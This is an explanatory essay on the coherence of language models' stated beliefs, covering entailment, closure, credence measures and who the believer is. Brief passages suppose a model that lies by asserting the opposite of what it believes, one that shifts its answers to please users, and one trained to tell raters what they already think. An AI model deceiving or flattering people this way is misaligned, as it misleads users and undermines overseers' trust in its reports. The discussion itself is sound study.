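# Coherence of language model beliefs and how their contents are individuated

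## Basic ideas of belief, content and entailment

A language model's beliefs are coherent to the extent that the things it affirms and denies fit together. Suppose a model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) is shown a photograph of a cup and a dog. Asked whether the cup is to the right of the dog, it answers yes. Asked in a separate conversation about the same photograph whether the dog is to the left of the cup, it answers no. These answers conflict, but it is not obvious why. The model may have contradicted itself by affirming and denying the same thing. It may have affirmed one thing and missed another that follows from it. Or it may have no settled opinion about the cup and the dog, so that its answers differed by chance.

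The answers may also seem to conflict only because the questions are ambiguous. A dog has a right side of its own, so "to the right of the dog" could mean on the dog's right, whichever way it faces, while "to the left of the cup" most naturally means left as the viewer sees it. If the dog faces the camera, both answers could be true. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) makes the general point that when people can legitimately read two paraphrases differently, different answers are not evidence of failure. In this example, both questions are therefore about left and right as they appear in the photograph.

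The pair is invented, but models do produce pairs like it. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, the small model Molmo-7B-D had the true claim "F is in front of K" in its reasoning. It then answered restatements of that claim correctly 99% of the time, but the question "Is K behind F?" only 17% of the time. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) used only text. They described a queue of people in sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then made a second version by rewriting some of these as "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffling the sentences. They asked the same yes-or-no question about the two ends of the queue in both versions. For queues of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 gave both versions the same answer 79% of the time without reasoning first, and 99% of the time at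 high reasoning effort. On a separate set with 2,048 people, which also changed how the sentences were presented, agreement at high effort was 67%.

Newer models still contradict themselves on harder tasks. *Seeking in Space* (2026) measured how often a model's answers to linked spatial questions conflicted. Along the benchmark's "oracle route" through each scene, the rate was below 2.5% for Claude Opus, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet. When proprietary models explored for themselves, they gave conflicting answers to 10 to 37% of the paired questions that swapped the standpoint with the object faced. No conflict arose where every answer was correct, because truths never conflict. Someone who has not seen the photograph can therefore tell from a conflict that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

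### How a model produces a yes or a no

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), the most probable token after "To be or not to" might be "be". The model learns to do this by training on an enormous body of text, and a second stage of training turns it into something that answers questions. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that such a system only predicts tokens, because the objective it was trained on does not fully describe what it does.

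For a yes-or-no question, the probabilities that matter most are those of "Yes" and "No" at the point where the answer begins. The network gives each token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and a standard formula, set out in *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The number *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible tokens and "Yes" scores one point higher, then "Yes" has a probability of 73% at *T* = 1, 88% at *T* = 0.5 and 62% at *T* = 2. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A model that reasons before answering first draws hundreds or thousands of tokens in this way, and its final yes or no depends on them.

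At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time, but in practice it may not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to server load. The number of requests the server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum.

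In the case of the cup and the dog, suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 on both questions. Its dispositions then match, but if someone asks each question once, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A single mismatched pair is therefore weak evidence of any fault beyond uncertainty, so a tester has to repeat the questions or look at the probabilities.

Repeating a question does not remove the influence of its wording. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten frontier models whether they approved of a course of action and, in a separate call, whether they opposed it. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" was listed first. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a bias of 0.91 on a scale whose maximum is 1. Of this, 0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and 0.21 a bias towards the option listed last.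 Huang found no clear preference for rejecting the action itself. Someone who asked only one of the two questions would have mistaken the model's bias towards certain answers for a moral view.

A model's earlier answers can also influence its later ones, which is why the cup-and-dog questions come in separate conversations. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) fixed a model's answer to one question, such as "Is chess a sport?", as either yes or no, and measured how much this changed the odds of a yes to another, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?". In all 22 models tested, the first answer shifted the second, towards it for some pairs of questions and away from it for others. If both questions about the photograph had come in one conversation, the second answer might have depended more on the first answer than on the photograph.

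Answers can still be evidence of what a model believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated each answer as a noisy sign of a single underlying degree of belief. They gave models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three areas, including kidney disease screening. One number inferred from some of the responses predicted the others well for the most capable models, but much less well for weaker ones.

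### Belief and content

Philosophers usually treat belief as an attitude that someone takes to a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that expresses the proposition. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, Yifeng doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years, while somebody else may hope, fear or believe that it will. The proposition is also called the content of the attitude. A content is what someone believes or says, and it is what is true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the example of the belief that the earth moves. The content of this belief is that the earth moves, and the belief is true if and only if the earth moves.

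Whether language models have attitudes of this kind is contested. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that something can be neither rational nor irrational, like a toaster, because standards of rationality do not apply to it. A model's *stated beliefs* are the beliefs an observer attributes to it based on its answers, regardless of what its internal states represent.

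Different sentences can express the same content. A German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" have said the same thing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) explains. One sentence can also express different contents, as "I ski" does when John says it and when Mary says it. Counting a model's beliefs is therefore different from counting the sentences it accepts, and requires a rule for when two sentences express the same content. Philosophers call this a rule for the individuation of content.

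"Schnee ist weiss" and "Snow is white" clearly have the same content. It is harder to say whether "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" do, and Bertrand Russell saw reasons for both answers. Orilia (2022) finds two opposed arguments in Russell's *Principles of Mathematics* (1903). The first is that "is above" and "is below" seem to differ in meaning, so they ought to stand for different relations. The second is that when an airplane flies over a bird, "the airplane is above the bird" and "the bird is below the airplane" surely describe just one fact, which suggests one relation. In 1903 Russell favored the first argument. A decade later, in a manuscript on the theory of knowledge, he accepted relations that have no built-in direction, which fits the second argument better.

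Part of the difficulty is that philosophers want contents to play several roles: what sentences mean, what people believe, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) discusses David Lewis's suspicion that the ordinary conception of a proposition was "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata". If Lewis was right, a rule for individuating contents that suits one role may suit another badly. For instance, a single fact may be enough to settle whether two sentences are true together, but not whether someone who accepts the first will accept the second.

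### Possible worlds and entailment

Possible worlds are the standard tool for comparing the contents of sentences. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. A battle that was won might have been lost, or, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*, a distant star might never have formed. The actual world is one possible world, and a world in which the cup stands on the other side of the dog is another.

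Sentence A entails sentence B when B is true in every possible world in which A is true. For example, "The cup is red" entails "the cup is coloured". Two sentences are necessarily equivalent when they are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so that each entails the other. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) is the pair "you have a 40% chance of succeeding" and "you have a 60% chance of failing".

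The table sorts the worlds that contain the cup and the dog into three groups, based on where the cup is from the viewer's perspective.

| Sentence | Cup on the right | Cup on the left | Cup directly behind the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is to the right of the dog | true | false | false |
| The dog is to the left of the cup | true | false | false |
| The cup is to one side of the dog | true | true | false |

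The first sentence entails the third, because the third is true wherever the first is. The third does not entail the first, since the cup may be on the left. The first two sentences are true in exactly the same cases, so they are necessarily equivalent, and the model's yes and no cannot both be correct. The table does not show whether the model has accepted and rejected the same content, or accepted one content and rejected another.

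Entailment holds whether or not anyone notices it. On the usual assumption that mathematical truths hold in every possible world, the axioms of arithmetic entail every truth of arithmetic, including those that nobody has proved. People can also miss much simpler equivalences. For example, they are more inclined to expect a good outcome when they hear that the chance of success is 40% than when they hear that the chance of failure is 60%.

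### What can replace what

One way to test how finely a piece of language distinguishes contents is to replace a sentence inside it with another and see whether the truth value of the whole can change. A sentence's truth value is called its extension, and its pattern of truth values across all possible worlds is called its intension. Three kinds of context are named after these two terms.

A context is extensional if replacing a sentence in it with another of the same truth value never changes the truth value of the whole. "It is not the case that …" is extensional: inserting any true sentence makes the whole false.

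A context is intensional if swapping sentences with the same truth value can change the truth value of the whole, but swapping necessarily equivalent sentences never does. "Necessarily, …" is the usual example. "2 + 2 = 4" and "snow is white" are both true, but only the first is necessarily true, so replacing the first with the second turns a truth into a falsehood. Replacing "2 + 2 = 4" with "equilateral triangles are equiangular" keeps the whole sentence true, since both are true in every possible world.

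In a hyperintensional context even necessarily equivalent sentences cannot always replace each other. "Ana believes that …" looks like such a context. A whistle-pig is a woodchuck, so "all woodchucks are woodchucks" and "all woodchucks are whistle-pigs" are true in the same worlds, namely all of them. If Ana has never heard the word "whistle-pig", it seems that Ana believes the first and not the second. Some philosophers resist this conclusion. Robert Stalnaker holds that what a person like Ana lacks is knowledge of what the second sentence says, and Timothy Williamson that our intuitions about such cases come from unreliable rules of thumb. (Some writers call every context that is not extensional "intensional", belief included, which hides the point at issue.)

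The model's case has the same form. Replacing the embedded sentence in "the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog" with its equivalent gives "the model believes that the dog is to the left of the cup". If belief contexts are only intensional, the second report is true whenever the first is, and the model believes the claim it answered no to. If they are hyperintensional, the first report can be true while the second is false.

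### Consistency and closure

A set of beliefs is consistent if there is at least one possible world in which all of them are true. It is closed under entailment if it includes everything that the beliefs in it entail.

How much processing a system needs to close its beliefs under entailment depends on how it stores them. Lewis, among others, suggested that beliefs may be organised like a map. A map that places the cup to the right of the dog also places the dog to the left of the cup. Jerry Fodor took beliefs to be more like sentences in an inner language. A system that has stored only the sentence "the cup is to the right of the dog" needs a further step to infer that the dog is to the left of the cup, and it can fail to take that step. We can't tell from a model's answers alone which account fits it, but we can tell whether it accepts the second claim once it has accepted the first.

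Are language models' stated beliefs closed under entailment? And how does the answer depend on what counts as two sentences saying the same thing?

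## What counts as a language model's stated belief

Hofweber and colleagues think it is too quick to conclude that a language model has beliefs because it gives correct answers. The argument is that if a model reliably answers "Paris" when people ask for the capital of France, it seems to know the capital, and whoever knows something also believes it. But people can also learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, and neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states is a belief.

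### Truth as the standard of belief

Their argument starts from a difference between belief and other ways of representing things, such as imagining. Being false is enough to make a belief defective. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not.

The next premise is that an internal state of a pre-trained model, which has learned only to predict text, functions correctly if it helps to predict the training text. This holds even if the model has built up a detailed picture of the world, because a false but simpler picture that gave better predictions would not be defective. Truth is therefore not the standard for any of the model's states, so none of them is a belief.

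Chatbots have had more training than this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to adjust the model. If the raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for, and Hofweber and colleagues think that such states may be beliefs. They mention that developers could also get this result by connecting the model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or by training it on text selected for being true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the result depends on what the states are supposed to achieve.

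The premise about prediction is open to doubt. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text about it. Some grasp of physics helps predict the next word of a physics textbook, so training may favour states that track the physical facts. Hofweber and colleagues anticipate this and answer that truth is then only a means to prediction. But natural selection similarly favoured human brains that aided survival and reproduction, which a useful falsehood would have served as well as a truth. If human beliefs still have truth as their standard, the fact that a model's training had another goal does not show that it has no beliefs.

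Human feedback may also not be the right standard. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and raters may also reward an answer for being helpful or elegant. A model trained this way could become good at saying what raters already think.

### Whether models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of coherence apply to models fine-tuned for truthfulness but not, in general, to pre-trained ones. They reason that people's beliefs should contain no contradictions because people learn from the world, which contains none. A pre-trained model learns from text whose writers contradict one another, and a good model of that text will reproduce the contradictions. If most writers say yes to one question and no to an equivalent one, a model that does the same has predicted them correctly. In a model fine-tuned for truthfulness,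 however, contradictory beliefs are a fault because they cannot all be true.

The standard that beliefs should be true supports a ban on contradictions, but it does not by itself support closure under entailment, which requires a model to believe everything its beliefs entail. Suppose a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog and has no opinion on whether the dog is to the left of the cup. It has missed a consequence of its belief, but it has no false belief.

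Even where the norm against contradiction applies, it is hard to tell whether a model is breaking it. A fine-tuned model that contradicts itself may be failing to aim at truth, or it may be successfully reproducing incoherent text, as it was earlier trained to do. To distinguish these cases, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text whose coherence the experimenter controls. They report that in related experiments a model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in its training text, and they take this largely as evidence that rational norms have an effect. The inference looks weak, since a model that only learned its data would show the same pattern.

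### From tokens to a degree of belief

A model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas a credence, or degree of belief, applies to a whole proposition. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection, in which they ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and work out how likely it is to agree.

The simplest version would equate the model's credence in *p* with the probability that its next token is "Yes". This gives too low a figure, because the model might instead agree by saying "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". So the next step is to add up the probabilities of all such replies, the assent sequences:

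as(*p*) = Σ P(*s* | Is it the case that *p*?), summed over every assent sequence *s*

The figure is still too low if the model sometimes avoids the question, for instance by saying that an AI cannot address such issues. The last step is therefore to define ds(*p*) in the same way for dissenting replies, such as "no" and "never", and to compare assent with assent and dissent together:

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

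Suppose a model assents to *p* with probability 0.60, dissents with probability 0.20 and gives some other reply with probability 0.20. Its credence in *p* is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. In practice, a tester may be able to estimate this closely enough by counting only "yes" and "no".

Dividing assent by the sum of assent and dissent hides how often the model gives neither answer. Assent of 0.03 and dissent of 0.01 give 0.75, although the model outputs something else 96% of the time. A tester could tell the model to answer only yes or no, but that changes the prompt, and Hofweber and colleagues want a method that works on any model as it stands.

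Hedged replies such as "I am quite sure that *p*" count as neither assent nor dissent. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that such a reply combines a plain assent to *p* with a comment on the speaker's confidence. A model ought to say that it is sure only when its credence is high, and a tester may want to check whether it does. This check would be partly circular if hedged replies helped determine the credence. However, excluding hedged replies makes the credence of a model that hedges nearly everything depend on its few unhedged answers.

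The formula does not guarantee coherent credences, because a model's credences in *p* and in not-*p* come from two separate questions and need not add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues argue that they should add up to 1 for models that aim at truth, using a measure of inaccuracy called the Brier score. This is the sum of the squared distances between credences and truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A model with credence 0.7 in both *p* and not-*p* scores 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, whichever of them is true. With 0.5 in both it would score 0.50, so it would be more accurate either way. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that is more accurate whichever propositions are true.

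Credences can also fail to add up to 1 for a simpler reason, such as the bias towards the word "no" that Huang found. The formula might give a model with that bias a credence of 0.3 in *p* and 0.3 in not-*p*. The model's beliefs would then look incoherent, although the mismatch comes from how it answers questions.

The measure fails altogether when a model lies by asserting the opposite of what it believes. If a model believes *p* but answers "no", the formula gives it a low credence in *p*, because it infers belief only from the answer. Hofweber and colleagues accept this and say that they measure only "revealed belief". Detecting the lie would require evidence of belief from outside the model's text, such as probes of its internal states.

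### Other ways to read off a belief

Testers cannot always see a model's token probabilities, and these are less informative when the model reasons before it answers. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the answer then follows one sampled line of reasoning, so its probability reflects that line rather than the model's overall judgement. Suppose seven out of ten lines of reasoning end in a near-certain yes and three in a near-certain no. The formula will give a credence close to 1 or close to 0, depending on which line the tester sampled.

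The alternatives are to take a single answer, to repeat the question and count the answers, or to ask the model to state a probability in words. A stated probability is another assertion, with its own content. Hofweber and colleagues note that being 99% confident that Paris is in France is different from believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France. Similarly, a model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads may be almost certain that 50% is correct.

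The method used to measure a model's belief can create or hide an incoherence. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 when asked whether the cup is to the right of the dog, and with probability 0.6 when asked whether the dog is to the left of the cup, and otherwise answers "no". When asked how confident it is of either claim, it answers "about 80%". The two claims are equivalent, so the model appears incoherent if we measure its belief by the probability of "yes", but coherent if we use the confidence it reports.

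| Method | Cup to the right of the dog | Dog to the left of the cup | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer to each question | yes or no | yes or no | in 42% of trials |
| Majority of many answers | yes | yes | none |
| Minimal Assent Connection | 0.90 | 0.60 | unequal credences in equivalent claims |
| Probability in words | about 80% | about 80% | none |

A tester who took the majority answer to each question would find the model consistent, while one who asked each question only once might find a contradiction. The Minimal Assent Connection gives the most informative result in this case, since it shows that the model favors the same position on both questions but that the wording affects how strongly.

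Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it at least plausible that language models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. But they worry that experimenters' techniques may not track those credences, in which case the published figures for models' confidence could be generally false even if models do have credences.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

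Another approach is interpretationism, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. For example, a desire for coffee explains why someone buys a cup far more simply than the biology of their cells would, but a desire to reach the ground explains an apple's fall no better than gravity does.

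Lederman and Mahowald describe a case in which attributing an intention to a model seems to explain its behaviour. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe them under an invented name. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre, and the easiest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) also ties belief to behaviour, and considers the word "belief" more fitting for systems that act than for a bare model that only computes probabilities.

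Interpretationism assumes a rational believer, so conflicting answers, such as a yes about the cup and a no about the dog, count against the model having a belief at all. An interpretationist would sooner say that the model has no settled opinion than that it has two contradictory ones.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability of this kind potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply they discuss is that each session with a model produces a different agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to achieve it without changing its beliefs. If so, its beliefs might be perfectly coherent, but its answers would be a poor guide to them. They leave the question open even for coding agents, which make plans, run tests and try again when a plan fails, but take their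 goals from the user's prompt.

### Answers with no meaning

On a more radical view, a model's answers have no meaning, so they can be neither coherent nor incoherent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words get their meaning on an occasion from the speaker's intentions. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether "bat" refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that models have no such intentions because models learn only which tokens tend to go together. Random sampling can also lead a model to give inconsistent answers to the same question, which is not how someone chooses words to express a belief. On their view, readers supply an "ersatz" meaning, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand spelled out an English sentence.

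One of their supporting claims, that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) in either sense, is wrong. The vector that enters the network is the same, but each layer then updates it using the surrounding words, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain. There is also evidence of states that work somewhat like intentions. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to find a rhyme for "grab it". An internal feature representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and then steered the line towards that word.

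Lederman and Mahowald show how a model's outputs could have meaning even if the model has no intentions. A photocopy of a biography has meaning because the biographer's words did, and a model's sentences may similarly inherit meaning from its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the model would have learned the same weights if the training text had had the same form but a different meaning. But a photocopier would also produce the same copy whatever the original meant, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. It is less clear whether a sentence that nobody has written before can inherit meaning as a copy does.

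Observers can test the coherence of a language model's outputs without settling whether those outputs have genuine meaning. They can read two outputs as ordinary English and ask whether both could be true. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the outputs have only ersatz meaning, the outputs can still be true or false, and any conflict is between the sentences as people read them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing mental states to models as long as the attributions carry no heavy metaphysical commitments, and attributing a stated belief meets that condition.

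### Saying and believing

Speakers who have beliefs can still say things they do not believe. G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. On the usual explanation, people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. The absurdity goes away when someone merely reads the words aloud.

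Zheng and colleagues presented 12 models with sentences of Moore's type, spoken by someone called Robin, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. With reasoning switched on, acceptance of the Moore-type sentences rose by 53 percentage points when Robin was reading from a worksheet, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

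The models did less well at connecting the sentence to Robin's state of mind. Most of them expected Robin to assert what she believes, even when it goes against her evidence. But when asked what situation Robin might be in when she uttered the paradoxical sentence, they often accepted situations in which their own answers implied she would not have said it. Reasoning made these mismatches more common. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in their reasoning more than 89% of the time.

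These judgements are about Robin, so they don't settle whether the models believe what they themselves say. But the worksheet is relevant to tests of coherence. A model that is playing a part or continuing someone else's text may be like Robin reading aloud. If what it says then conflicts with its ordinary answers, that is not enough to show that its beliefs conflict.

### Whose belief it is

If Ana says that the cup is to the right of the dog and Ben says that it is not, they disagree, but neither is inconsistent. Likewise, a model's conflicting answers are inconsistent in this sense only if they belong to the same believer.

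In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs, to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. He rejects the more obvious candidate, the model itself (the network with its trained weights). According to Beckmann and Butlin, his reasons are that a model is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts. The hardware is no better a candidate, because several servers may handle parts of one conversation and one chip may handle many conversations at once.

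Beckmann and Butlin defend a similar view, on which the believer is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Within a conversation, the network stores what it has computed about earlier tokens and uses it to process later ones. If the service switches to a different model halfway, the new model receives the transcript but must compute its own internal states. If it takes over a rhyme after "His hunger", it might aim for "habit" where the old model was aiming for "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation has two successive minds, whereas Chalmers would allow one. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that there is even one lasting believer, because he thinks only the transcript and the weights link each step to the next. The stored computations are a good reply to Birch, since they carry far more information than the transcript does.

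The believer might also be a persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant, with its own traits and beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues, who found that an internal signal marking whether a model represents a claim as true or false depends on the persona. This suggests that an assistant and a villain played by the same model may differ in what they take to be true, as well as in what they say. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously both a persona confined to one conversation and one that recurs across many.

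This creates a dilemma for tests of consistency. The questions about the cup and the dog came in separate conversations, so the yes and the no are inconsistent beliefs of a single believer only if the same believer gave both answers. That is the case if the believer is the model or a recurring persona, but if each conversation has its own believer, the answers show two believers disagreeing. Asking both questions in one conversation would ensure a single believer on most of these views, but the first answer might then influence the second, as in Armstrong's experiments.

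Repeated sampling has the same problem. If 75% of fresh conversations produce a yes, that figure may be the share of many believers who are sure, rather than one believer's credence of 0.75. The Minimal Assent Connection avoids this for a model that answers without reasoning, because it takes all the probabilities from one conversation, before the model has said anything.

Tests that use separate conversations are still worth running. If the weights, instructions and persona stay the same, a repeatable difference between the answers must come from the wording of the questions, so we can reasonably attribute both answers to the model in that persona. Someone who insists that each conversation has a new believer can say instead that the model reliably produces believers who disagree about the same photograph. On both descriptions, whether a user gets a wrong answer depends on how they word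 the question.

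## Consistency, closure and probability as separate demands

Even if a single believer gave all the answers, they can fail to fit together in several ways. Each of the following demands rules out a different failure:

- *Non-contradiction*: do not believe both A and not-A.
- *Joint consistency*: have only beliefs that can all be true together.
- *One-premise closure*: if you believe A, and A entails B, believe B.
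- *Many-premise closure*: if you believe A₁, …, Aₙ, and together they entail B, believe B.
- *Recognised closure*: believe B if your beliefs entail it and you recognise that they do.
- *Equivalence*: if A and B are necessarily equivalent, take the same attitude to both.

A model can believe A, disbelieve A or do neither. Disbelieving A counts here as believing not-A, which is the natural way to read a model's "no".

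A believer can meet some of these demands and break others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes someone who believes that Ann is either at the museum or at the concert, but disbelieves that she is at the museum and disbelieves that she is at the concert. No two of these beliefs have the form A and not-A, yet the three cannot all be true. If someone believes that the cup is red but has no opinion on whether it is coloured, their beliefs are consistent but not closed. If someone believes every sentence, their beliefs are closed, because there is nothing left to add, but inconsistent.

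One-premise closure does not guarantee many-premise closure. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022) gives the example of someone who believes that it will rain, and that if it rains their neighbour will take an umbrella to work. This person might accept everything that follows from either belief alone and still have no opinion on whether the neighbour will take an umbrella, even though the two beliefs together entail that the neighbour will.

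Equivalence is weaker than one-premise closure. Anyone who meets one-premise closure also meets equivalence, since necessarily equivalent sentences entail each other. But a believer can accept both "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" without a view on whether the cup is to one side of the dog, which each sentence entails. Recognised closure can be very weak, because a believer who never notices an entailment meets it automatically.

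Many-premise closure and non-contradiction together guarantee joint consistency. If the person looking for Ann drew every conclusion from their beliefs, they would infer from "museum or concert" and "not the museum" that she is at the concert. They already believe that she is not, so they would believe both that she is at the concert and that she is not.

### Denying a consequence and withholding judgement

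Suppose a language model says that a cup is red, and someone asks it whether the cup is coloured. If the model says no, its two statements cannot both be true. If it says it can't tell, it has failed to draw a conclusion, but its statements are consistent. It can fix the second failure just by adding a belief, but to fix the first it has to retract one of its statements.

People may withhold judgement because they are waiting for more evidence or because they have never considered the question. A test that allows only "yes" and "no" cannot record this. A model with no opinion has to choose one of the words, and if it chooses "no", it will seem to have denied a consequence of its beliefs. The model can therefore be scored as inconsistent when it only lacks a belief, a difference that a third answer option would show.

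### Closure as description, ideal and commitment

On some theories, people's beliefs are in fact closed under entailment. In the logic of belief that Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, someone believes A if A is true in every world that their beliefs leave open, and closure follows from this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, the axioms of arithmetic entail it, so closure implies that everyone who has ever accepted the axioms also believed the conjecture, including people who had never heard of it and people who had studied it and could not decide. If the conjecture is false, the same problem arises for its negation.

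A defender of closure could reply, as Stalnaker does about Ana and the whistle-pigs, that these people don't know what the sentence expresses. This is harder to accept of a mathematician who understands every word in it. The defender could instead retreat to recognised closure. The example doesn't count against that, because nobody recognises an entailment before finding a proof. But even recognised closure may be false of real believers. Holliday (2012) points out in *Knowing What Follows* that someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without "putting two and two together".

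Closure might instead be an ideal that rational believers ought to meet, in which case people's lapses do not refute it. Gilbert Harman objected that it would be a bad ideal. Someone who believes that they are wearing blue socks would also have to believe that they are wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, and infinitely many other useless things. Harman concluded that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". Because people have limited time and memory, it is sensible for them to ignore most consequences of what they believe.

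Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reply that the situation changes once a question has come up. Suppose another neighbour asks you whether the man next door will take his umbrella. You may not care, but you can see that the answer follows from what you believe, and nobody could criticise you for accepting it. This reply supports closure only for questions that have come up, since you may still ignore the rest. It matters for language models because a tester always raises the question, so avoiding clutter does not justify a model's failure to accept an obvious consequence when asked about it.

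The clutter objection also assumes that each belief takes up space. If beliefs are organised like a map, a believer who has recorded the blue socks needs no extra storage for "blue socks or flying pigs".

Harman also objected that logic does not determine which belief a person should change. If you believe A, and that A implies B, but the evidence against B is overwhelming, you should probably give up either A or the belief that A implies B. This suggests a weaker ideal, one of the many that John MacFarlane classified, which is that you should not believe the premises of a valid argument while disbelieving its conclusion. You can comply by dropping a premise or withholding judgement on the conclusion, so the rule never forces you to form a trivial belief.

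Even the weaker ideal may be too demanding when the shortest proof of a conclusion has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. In *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, Steinberger (2018) argues that the debate has failed to distinguish three types of assessment, only one of which gives directions to the person reasoning. The distinction helps here because people may still be able to use a standard that nobody can fully meet to judge which of two sets of beliefs is better, even though an instruction that nobody can follow is useless.

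Closure can also be a claim about commitment. Peter Milne argues that when people assert something, they offer it to others as true, and whatever follows from a truth is also true, so they have to stand by the consequences of what they said or take it back. This does not imply that they already believe the consequences, so Goldbach's conjecture is no objection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that anyone with inconsistent beliefs would be committed to everything, since in classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence. But if the commitment is to either defend a consequence or retract a claim that led to it, people who have contradicted themselves can meet it by retracting. This kind of commitment suits stated beliefs well. A model that has told a user the cup is red is committed to either agreeing that it is coloured or correcting the original statement,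 whatever the model's internal states are like.

### How uncertainty adds up

So far belief has been all or nothing. For credences, the counterpart of one-premise closure is:

if A entails B, then cr(A) ≤ cr(B)

If A entails B, credence in B should be at least as high as credence in A, because B is true in every world where A is true, and perhaps in others. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that the cup is to the right of the dog should have a credence of at least 0.7 that it is to one side of the dog. Necessarily equivalent sentences entail each other, so they should get equal credences.

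With several premises, it is easier to work with uncertainty, which is 1 minus the credence: u(A) = 1 − cr(A). If A₁, …, Aₙ together entail B, then:

u(B) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ)

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that it is false cannot be greater than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. Hartry Field proposed this inequality as a norm that connects logic with degrees of belief. Someone who violates it can correct this by raising their credence in the conclusion or lowering their credence in the premises.

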